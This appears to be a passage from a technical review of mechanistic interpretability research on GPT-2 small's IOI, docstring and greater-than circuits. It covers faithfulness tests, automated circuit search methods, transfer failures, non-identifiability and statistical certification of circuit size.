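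The researchers defend free mixing by arguing that the claimed IOI mechanism doesn't depend on the place or the object, and that all the prompts still follow the same template. But free mixing also replaces context that the circuits were never meant to supply. If the clean prompt is about a kiss and the corrupted one is about a snack, the rest of the model processes a different sentence from the circuit. The original pairing lowers the mean divergence by 89% for IOI, 65% for docstring and 96% for greater-than, so much of the divergence under free mixing probably comes from lost context rather than from the circuits failing to choose between names, arguments or years.

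Rare but severe failures remain with the original pairing. For IOI, 99.9% of pairs are at most 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, but the maximum is 15. Such cases would barely change an average over a few hundred prompts.

The test is less adversarial than its name suggests, because the researchers sampled prompts at random instead of searching for bad ones. The true maximum could therefore be higher. Percentiles are easier to bound. To get an upper limit for the *p*th percentile from *n* independent samples, the researchers sort the samples and take the one at position (*p* + ε)*n*, slightly further up than *p* itself. The limit is too low only if at least that many samples fall below the true percentile, so

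probability that the limit holds = P(*Y* < (*p* + ε)*n*)

where *Y* follows a binomial distribution with *n* trials and probability *p*. For the 99th percentile with ε = 0.005, 1,049 samples are enough for 95% confidence. The freely mixed pairs reuse the same 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts, so they are not a million independent samples. Counting them as 1,000, which is cautious, gives a confidence of 93%.

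### Romantic objects and a parameter called "file"

With the original pairing, the circuit predicted the wrong name on all ten of the worst IOI prompts listed. In the first, Stephen and Jacob are together and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The full model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob", with a logit 6.5 higher than any other token's. The S-inhibition heads are supposed to prevent this error.

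Four of these ten prompts involve a kiss and three a necklace, although the dataset has eight objects. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped the freely mixed pairs by object, the most extreme divergences were also especially high for "kiss" and "necklace". They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are normally inactive but become active when the object is romantic. They did not identify any such parts. Romance also can't be the whole explanation, because a basketball appears in four of the ten worst freely mixed pairs, including the worst, and the circuit also did badly on some other combinations of object and place.

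The object can matter to the full model too. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts with eight objects, a different set from the one in the adversarial test. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys", or 93%, but on only 7.5% of the others. The failure rate for "the keys" was at least 75% in every other random sample of prompts. They counted any answer other than the right name as a failure, so in many of these cases the model may have continued with a word such as "the" but still preferred the right name to the wrong one. Even so, the object affected the model's answers, whereas the three-step account of the task implies that the objects are interchangeable.

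Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs under free mixing use the same corrupted prompt, which defines a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit's top answer was "file", a word that doesn't occur in the clean prompt. Components outside the circuit can therefore carry an argument name to the output. With the original pairing, the circuit usually chose an argument from the clean prompt, but often one that had already appeared in the docstring. The researchers looked for a general explanation of the docstring failures but could not confirm one.

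The greater-than circuit did best. Its worst freely mixed pairs combine a late start year, such as 1694, with a corrupted year ending in "01". This is to be expected, since few answers are valid for the first prompt and almost all are valid for the second. The circuit's top answer still matched the model's in all ten of these pairs. With the original pairing, the worst case is a start year of 1520, where GPT-2 small's top answers are 30, 25 and 40 and the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. All of these are valid, but the circuit doesn't reproduce the model's tendency to favor round numbers.

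The figures for free mixing may be unreliable, because the listed answers do not always fit them. In one IOI pair, the circuit ranks the right name, "Erica", first, yet the paper gives a KL divergence of 13.35. The model strongly favours "Erica", so a divergence that high would require the circuit to give the name a probability well below 1 in 100,000. But the top-ranked token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 must have a probability of at least about 1 in 50,000. The greater-than answers also look too similar for divergences above 5. The answers listed for the original pairing look consistent with their scores, so those results are better evidence.

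### The IOI circuit beats the model when both names are repeated

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small does worse when both names occur twice, but left the circuit's behaviour on such prompts for later work. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the circuit on two variants, with 200 prompts of each. DoubleIO adds a short sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John gives her the drink, so both names occur twice. TripleIO adds another sentence about Mary, so her name occurs three times.

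| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

If the circuit found all the names and discarded every repeated one, it would have no name left in either variant. For TripleIO, Nainani and colleagues interpret the algorithm slightly differently, as discarding the most frequent name, which should make it answer "John". The circuit instead favours "Mary" about as strongly as it does on the original prompts. The full model favours "Mary" much less strongly than before, so the circuit performs the task better than the model it is meant to explain.

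Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The published circuit receives information about a repeated name only at the second "John". On the original prompts this loses nothing, because no other name is repeated. On a DoubleIO prompt it produces the following chain:

1. The test keeps the real signal at the second "John" but replaces the corresponding signal at the second "Mary" with an average.
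2. In the full model, duplicate-token head 3.0 responds about equally to the two repeated names. In the circuit, it responds more strongly to "John".
3. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 show the same change.
4. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention at the last token about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the circuit, it gives the second "John" more than twice as much attention as the second "Mary".
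5. The name movers therefore receive a strong signal to avoid "John" and a much weaker one to avoid "Mary", so they copy "Mary".

They call this "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second occurrence of the subject, John. It is a side effect of how researchers run the circuit and does not occur in the intact model.

Two of the S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may explain why the model still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". At the model's average logit difference on DoubleIO, "Mary" gets about 89% of the two names' combined probability.

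The result weakens the evidence for the first two steps of the algorithm, in which the model finds all the names and discards the repeated ones. Wang and colleagues specified in advance the position at which the circuit could detect a repetition, and the name at that position was always the wrong answer. The circuit could therefore score highly on the original prompts either by working out which name is repeated or by suppressing whatever name stands at that position. These methods give different results only when another name is repeated as well, and on those prompts the circuit behaves as if it suppresses the name at that position.

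### The same heads with a few more connections

To find out how GPT-2 small handles the new prompts, Nainani and colleagues restored connections that the original circuit had left out. On DoubleIO, the circuit matched the model most closely when they added ten connections from the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. Adding connections from the first "Mary" made little difference, and adding those from other words made the match worse. For TripleIO, they added ten more connections, from the third "Mary".

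| | Original IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Edges | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Adapted circuit's logit difference | 3.12 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| Recovery | 90% | 77% | 79% |

Adapting the circuit narrows the gap between circuit and model from 1.95 to 0.25 for TripleIO, but only from 0.60 to 0.50 for DoubleIO. On DoubleIO, the original circuit favours "Mary" too strongly and the adapted one favours it too weakly.

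The adapted circuits keep all the original heads and edges, partly because Nainani and colleagues started from the original circuit and only added to it. Repeating the path patching on the new prompts gives better evidence of reuse. The same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no other heads had notable ones. The earlier heads kept their influence, but they now passed on signals about both repeated names. The list of heads therefore applies better to the new prompts than the original connections or the three-step algorithm do.

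When both names are repeated, the model needs something other than repetition to choose between them. The model and the DoubleIO circuit both did better when "Mary" came first. Nainani and colleagues attribute this to previous-token head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name appears first, while the other previous-token head, 4.11, attends to both names about equally. Their evidence comes mainly from attention patterns, and they left the details of how the model chooses for later research.

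### Circuits found on one wording often fail on another

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested more systematically whether a circuit for one version of a task works on another. They made 32 variants of four tasks and used an automatic search to find a separate circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each circuit contained 5% of its model's edges. For IOI, the variants included a third person, an extra sentence about Mary, a passive construction, names in the opposite order, and labels such as "Person X" instead of names.

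For two variants *i* and *j*, they measured how much worse the circuit from *i* does on *j* than the circuit found on *j* itself:

shortfall = recovery on *j* by *j*'s circuit − recovery on *j* by *i*'s circuit

The test covered 136 pairs of variants, each in both directions. A circuit counted as failing to transfer if the shortfall was larger than the random variation in the test.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
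|---|---|---|---|
| IOI in GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| IOI in the larger models | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Remembering which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first of eight boxed objects recovered 93% on its own prompts but 27% when the question was about the eighth. Every pair transferred in both directions on only one task, completing a repeated sequence, which is the task closest to induction.

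These results don't directly test the published IOI circuit, because the circuits came from an automatic search, and some of the differences may come from that search rather than from the model. Under the threshold, even a small shortfall counts as a failure if it exceeds the random variation, so the table doesn't show how serious most failures were. GPT-2 small itself was much less accurate on two variants, at 61% with three people and 68% with the extra sentence, compared with over 94% on the other IOI variants.

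The failures to transfer are compatible with the reuse of heads in DoubleIO and TripleIO. The original circuit had the same 26 heads as the adapted circuits but fewer edges, and it matched the model poorly on those prompts. Edge overlap also predicted transfer only weakly. The two circuits in a pair shared a median of 45% of their combined edges when neither transferred, 55% when one did and 54% when both did.

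Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit can have a high average score while combining more than one mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for addition and for the boxed objects recovered only −17% and 12% on each other's task. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of both sets of prompts recovered 92% on addition and 70% on the boxed objects, at least as much as the separate circuits did. Only 28% of its edges belonged to both separate circuits, and most of the rest belonged to one or the other. A circuit found for a single task could combine different mechanisms in the same way.

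They propose sorting the prompts into groups before searching for circuits. They estimate how much every edge contributes on each prompt, then group prompts with similar patterns. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this mostly separated the two variants without using their labels. In four of those pairs, the circuits for the groups also showed a clear division between the variants. On the other pairs, sorting was not consistently better than dividing the prompts at random, so the method detects strong differences more reliably than subtle ones.

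### A separate circuit for every prompt

*Query Circuits* goes further and looks for the circuit behind a single answer. This avoids averaging over prompts that the model may process differently. Researchers can also study questions that don't fit a template, such as those in general-knowledge tests, for which they could not easily write hundreds of equivalent prompts.

On the IOI task, the gain in precision comes with a loss in recovered performance. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, circuits found from one prompt recovered on average less than 50% of the model's performance on that prompt. A circuit found from the whole dataset recovered about 65% of overall performance. The two figures were averaged differently, but one would expect a circuit made for a single prompt to fit that prompt better.

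The paper attributes the problem to the search method, which estimates the importance of edges one at a time and so ignores how they work together. Estimates from a single prompt are also noisy, and averaging over many prompts reduces the influence of an edge that scores high on one by chance. In one IOI example, the search failed on the original prompt but found small, faithful circuits when it used paraphrases of that prompt. The important edges must therefore have been much the same across those wordings, even though the search could not find them from the original.

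The paper improves the search by trying several candidate circuits for each prompt and keeping the best. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the resulting circuits recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average with 1.3% of its edges. But some of the gain comes simply from picking the highest-scoring candidate, and matching one answer is a weaker test than matching hundreds. A circuit for a single prompt also doesn't predict how the model handles any other prompt, so researchers can't use it to test a general account of how the model identifies an indirect object or compares two years without checking it on more examples.

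## Is the published circuit the only one that fits the behaviour?

Researchers traced the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits largely by hand, deciding at each step which connections to follow. Automated searches remove most of these decisions, so researchers can use them to check whether another method, or the same method with other prompts, finds the same circuit. If several circuits reproduce a behaviour equally well, a good faithfulness score isn't enough to show that the model uses the published one.

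### How automated searches choose edges

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which removes edges from the model one at a time:

1. The search starts with the complete graph and a threshold that the researcher chooses.
2. At the output, it takes each incoming edge in turn and replaces the edge's activation with its value on a corrupted prompt.
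3. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than the threshold, the search deletes the edge for good. Otherwise the edge stays.
4. The search moves back to earlier nodes and repeats the procedure until it reaches the input.

A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit. Because deletions are permanent, the order of the tests can also change the result, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one of their experiments. If a model has two redundant chains, deleting the first doesn't hurt performance while the second is intact, so the search keeps whichever chain it tests last. If it tested them in the opposite order, it would return the other chain, with the same score.

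ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effect of corrupting all of them from two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give the formula as

score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · slope of the loss

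where the slope is how fast the loss changes with the receiving node's input on the clean prompt.

This estimate goes wrong when the loss is flat near the clean value but not further away. For example, an activation might be 10 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Suppose the loss stays the same until the activation falls to 5, then rises by 0.4 for each further unit it falls. Corrupting the edge raises the loss by 2, but the slope at 10 is zero, so EAP scores the edge as zero.

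Hanna and colleagues therefore developed EAP-IG, which averages the slope over several inputs on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. With five steps, the activation in the example takes the values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The average slope is −0.16, which gives a score of 1.6, much closer to the true effect of 2.

Other searches learn a mask, which gives every node or edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its clean and corrupted activations. They train all the numbers together to keep the output close to the model's while using as few components as possible, then round each number to 0 or 1 to get a circuit. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) does this for edges. Training the whole mask together can account for how edges interact, which scoring edges separately can't, but it takes a lot of computation. The paper's search used 32 high-end graphics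 processors for a model with 13 billion parameters.

### The published circuits as an answer key

Conmy and colleagues had no known true circuit to compare against, so they graded searches against the published circuits. An edge counted as a correct find if it was in the published circuit and as a false alarm if it was not. For greater-than, ACDC selected 68 edges, which covered all five types of component in the circuit. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, so ACDC raised no false alarms, but it found fewer than a third of the 235 edges in the version of the circuit that Geng and colleagues used.

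Conmy and colleagues called their measures imperfect and reported that the results depended strongly on the corrupted prompts and on the quantity the search was meant to preserve. ACDC did well on the docstring task with a quantity specific to that task, but on IOI it did worse with the logit difference than with KL divergence.

Scoring a circuit search against the published circuits also assumes that those circuits are right. Some of their edges can be removed without harm, yet a search that leaves them out gets a lower score. A search also scores lower if it finds a different route through the model that works just as well.

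### Most of the right heads, but none of the behaviour

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that a circuit can contain most of the published circuit's nodes and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. One circuit found by EAP contained 90% of the nodes in the published IOI circuit, but its faithfulness was 0%, meaning it did no better than a model with every edge corrupted. The corresponding greater-than circuit had a faithfulness of 51%.

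Counting shared nodes gives every node equal weight and ignores how the nodes are connected. If a circuit includes every name mover but lacks the edges that carry the signal from the S-inhibition heads, nothing steers the name movers away from the repeated name. A few missing edges can therefore stop correctly identified heads from performing the task.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task, although both methods' circuits overlapped heavily with the published ones. On some tasks, circuits found by patching each edge were more faithful than either, so part of the difference between searches comes from errors in the estimated scores.

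Searches can also find circuits that score better than the published ones on the chosen measure, as Li and Janson showed for IOI and greater-than. On IOI, Bian and colleagues found edge circuits with a lower KL divergence and a higher logit difference than those from ACDC and EAP. Only the lower KL divergence is clearly an improvement, because a circuit with a higher logit difference may be overshooting the model's.

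*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* acknowledges that even a circuit with a perfect faithfulness score, meaning it matches the model's outputs exactly, can misrepresent how the model computes them.

### An agent that knew the IOI circuit by heart

Grading by agreement with published work has a further problem now that language models can do some of the research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025. They gave the agent the components of six published circuits and tools for examining them, and asked it to work out what each component does. Another language model compared its answers with the published ones. The agent matched many of them, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass.

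When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the heads by number and described their roles. It named all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads, but it also made mistakes, such as listing head 1.4, which is not in the published circuit, as a duplicate-token head. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, so its prior knowledge of the circuit would have been easy to miss.

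To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy on IOI hardly changed at moderate noise but dropped sharply when shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. An agent relying only on memory would not have been affected, so memory can't be the whole explanation. But its stable accuracy at moderate noise could reflect either memory or an ability to find patterns despite the noise. An agent's agreement with the published IOI account is therefore weak evidence for that account.

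A published IOI circuit in another model, Pythia-160M, includes a head labelled as a previous-token head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support that label. When the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the preceding token in only 42% of cases.

They also tried a test that needs no published answer. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1 on how well it put interchangeable heads together. The published IOI classes scored 0.21, while random groups averaged −0.28. This supports the published classes, although 0.21 is far from a clean separation. The one-pass system's best grouping also scored 0.21, but it may have been much the same as the published one, since IOI groupings closer to the published classes tended to score higher.

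### Several explanations survive a complete search

When two searches disagree, one of them may have failed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They asked whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one passes the tests used in mechanistic interpretability.

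The networks learned Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. Even a simple Boolean function can be computed in several ways. For example, "exactly one of A and B is true" can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two methods always give the same answer, so only evidence from inside the network could show which one it uses.

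Méloux and colleagues found that evidence from inside the network didn't single out one explanation either:

- Several circuits reproduced the behaviour of the same network.
- A single circuit could have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms passed causal tests of whether they matched the network's internal states.
- The same algorithm could match different parts of the network's activations.

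The result shows that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique answer, even under ideal conditions. Adding criteria might exclude some of the alternatives, and Méloux's group points to a framework that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests. The networks were multilayer perceptrons without attention, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-2 small has several equally good IOI circuits.

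### New prompts change the circuit

In language models, researchers can't list every circuit, but they can repeat a search and see whether the result changes. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied two reasons for such changes. One is the choice of prompts from the same set, and the other is their wording. They measured the similarity of two circuits as

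overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

To test how the choice of prompts affects the circuit, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and searched each separately. The EAP-IG circuits differed noticeably between samples, partly because EAP-IG weights all its steps equally, as if activations changed evenly between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, instead multiplies the slope at each step by the distance the activation actually moves. Its circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were no less faithful, so some of the instability comes from the search rather than the model.

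Differences caused by wording were harder to remove. Wu's team searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts with different sentence templates. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for choosing a singular or plural verb fell into two groups, each corresponding to a set of templates. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. The team also found differences between templates on the IOI and greater-than tasks. They conclude that no search is likely to find one complete circuit for a task, because a task can be worded in countless ways. Training models to have sparser connections didn't solve the problem.

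This conclusion may go too far. Searches on single prompts are noisy, as *Query Circuits* found on IOI, so two searches can return different edges even if the same edges would work for both prompts. The lack of overlap shows that the search results depend on the template. To show that the mechanism also depends on it, researchers have to test each circuit on the other template, as Rai and colleagues did for whole sets of prompts.

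### Three heads in GPT-2 small and two in its siblings

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the decisive information in the IOI task. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the repeated name:

1. The base prompt is the usual sentence in which John gives the drink, so the right answer is "Mary".
2. In the donor prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John".
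3. The researchers run the model on the base prompt, but at the last token they replace the outputs of a chosen set of heads with their outputs on the donor prompt.
4. The replacement succeeds if the model now prefers "John".

A set is sufficient if the replacement succeeds on more than a chosen share of pairs, usually 90%. For each model, He and colleagues picked the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 of their subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested each of the model's 144 heads alone and every pair of those heads.

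They did this for GPT-2 small and for five models with the same architecture, which Stanford researchers had trained with one recipe but different random seeds. The seed determines the starting weights and other random elements of training.

| Model | Accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
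| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |

The three heads in GPT-2 small are among the published circuit's four S-inhibition heads, the other being head 7.3. This fits the original account, since Wang and colleagues had already reversed the model's preference by inverting the signals from all four.

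The three heads do not replace the 26-head circuit, because the two teams used "sufficient" differently. Unlike Wang's team, He's team left the rest of the model running, so the earlier heads could still detect the repetition and the name movers could still copy a name. Their test identifies a point that the decisive information passes through, but not everything that produces or uses that information.

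In each of the five other models, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient. Head numbers can't be matched between these models because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, but layers are easier to compare. Every pair combines a head in layer 8 with one in layer 9 or 10, while the heads in GPT-2 small are in layers 7 and 8. The later heads in the pairs might work more like name movers, but the test can't show this because it measures only whether the answer changes.

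OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on different data and with a different recipe from the other five models, so the seed alone doesn't explain why it needs three heads and they need two. The result also depends on the threshold. At 95%, GPT-2 small needs four heads, three of the other models still need two, and the remaining two need three. Late in training, one of the five went from needing two heads at this threshold to three and back to two, while its accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

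### What it takes to certify a circuit's size

The success rate in GPT-2 small is only just above the 90% threshold, so a small sample of prompts could easily put it on the wrong side. He and colleagues calculated how many replacements are needed to establish such a claim with at most a 5% risk of error:

average number of replacements ≥ ln(1/0.05) / *D*

Here *D* is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes, one with the set's true success rate and one with the threshold rate. For success rates of 90.5% and 90%, *D* is about 0.00014, so the minimum is roughly 20,000. Their procedure needed a median of 93,916. For seed 81, whose best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, the minimum is about 70 and the median was 391. Near the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the minimum needed to establish a claim.

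The usual practice is to measure a success rate on a batch of prompts and report whether it clears the threshold. When the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this approach still accepted the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

The same paper applied its procedure to seven newer models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits. In one family, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads to recall capital cities, while versions with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters needed exactly three. All three models were almost perfectly accurate. Showing that no smaller set works took much more computation than showing that some set does, because it meant ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000 replacements per model.

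These results show that some claims about mechanisms can be settled even if a complete explanation cannot be identified. However, a certificate that one set of three heads is sufficient doesn't rule out other sufficient sets of three or show what the heads compute.

### Circuits that stay the same when prompts change

Instead of measuring how much circuits vary, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, keep only the parts that don't. Their method works with any search:

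1. Delete each prompt from the dataset at random with a fixed probability *p*, and search for a circuit using the prompts that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge is selected.
3. Keep an edge if the evidence shows that the search selects it in more than a share τ of such samples, for example 90%. Reject it if the search leaves it out that often.
4. Make no decision about the other edges, and leave them out of the circuit.

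With 99.9% confidence, the decisions to keep or reject an edge then stay the same after any *r* insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down

For IOI, *p* was 0.95 and τ was 0.90, so *r* = log(0.60) / log(0.95) ≈ 9.96, which rounds down to nine changes to a dataset of 100 prompts. Samples contained five prompts on average, so an edge was kept only if it mattered in almost any sample of about that size.

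Anani and colleagues used EAP-IG as the underlying search method and compared the smallest circuits that reached the highest accuracy. The table also includes the published circuits, in the versions that Geng and colleagues used.

| Circuit in GPT-2 small | IOI edges | Greater-than edges |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 963 (3%) | 235 (0.7%) |
| EAP-IG | About 9,700 (30%) | About 1,300 (4%) |
| EAP-IG, certified | About 4,200 (13%) | About 300 (1%) |

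Certification removed 58% of the IOI edges and 75% of the greater-than edges, and accuracy stayed at 100%. The certified IOI circuit is still more than four times as large as the published one. This may be partly because the stricter test requires the right answer to outrank every other token, not just the wrong name. The greater-than figures are less comparable because this version of the task accepts only the next year, such as 1800 after 1799.

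The guarantee covers a few changed prompts but not a new way of wording the task. When Anani's group added distracting clauses to the IOI prompts, the certified circuit needed 49% of all edges to reach its best accuracy, compared with 80% for ordinary EAP-IG. On a harder version with distractions, the certified circuit answered 91% of prompts correctly, compared with 79% for the full model. The higher accuracy is useful if the aim is to perform the task, but it means the circuit doesn't reproduce all the model's mistakes.

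A circuit can also be stable without being the only one that fits the behaviour. If a search always tests two redundant chains in the same order, it will return the same chain every time, and that chain will pass certification. *Certified Circuits* warns that readers could mistake a certified explanation for a complete one.

Circuit searches can also disagree because they use different models, prompts or ablations. Shared benchmarks remove this source of disagreement by keeping those settings the same. One is MIB, which Mueller and colleagues presented in 2025 and whose format He's team used for their multiple-choice task. Two different circuits can still get the same score, so ranking searches by score can't determine which circuit the model uses.

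### Rival circuits or parts of one mechanism?

Different circuits need not contradict each other, because each may describe part of the same mechanism. The 68 edges that ACDC selected for greater-than all lie within the published circuit, so the two results differ only in how much they include. The three heads that carry the decisive information in GPT-2 small also belong to the published IOI circuit, and the circuits that Nainani and colleagues adapted from the IOI circuit keep all its heads and edges.

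This explanation is less convincing when circuits for the same task share almost no edges, as Wu's team found for some templates. The circuits could still be parts of a larger mechanism that uses different routes for different sentences, but a mechanism that needs a new route for each wording would not be the compact algorithm the published accounts describe. The explanation also can't account for all the results from small networks, where a single circuit had several interpretations. Those interpretations disagree about what the same components compute, so combining them would not produce a more complete account.
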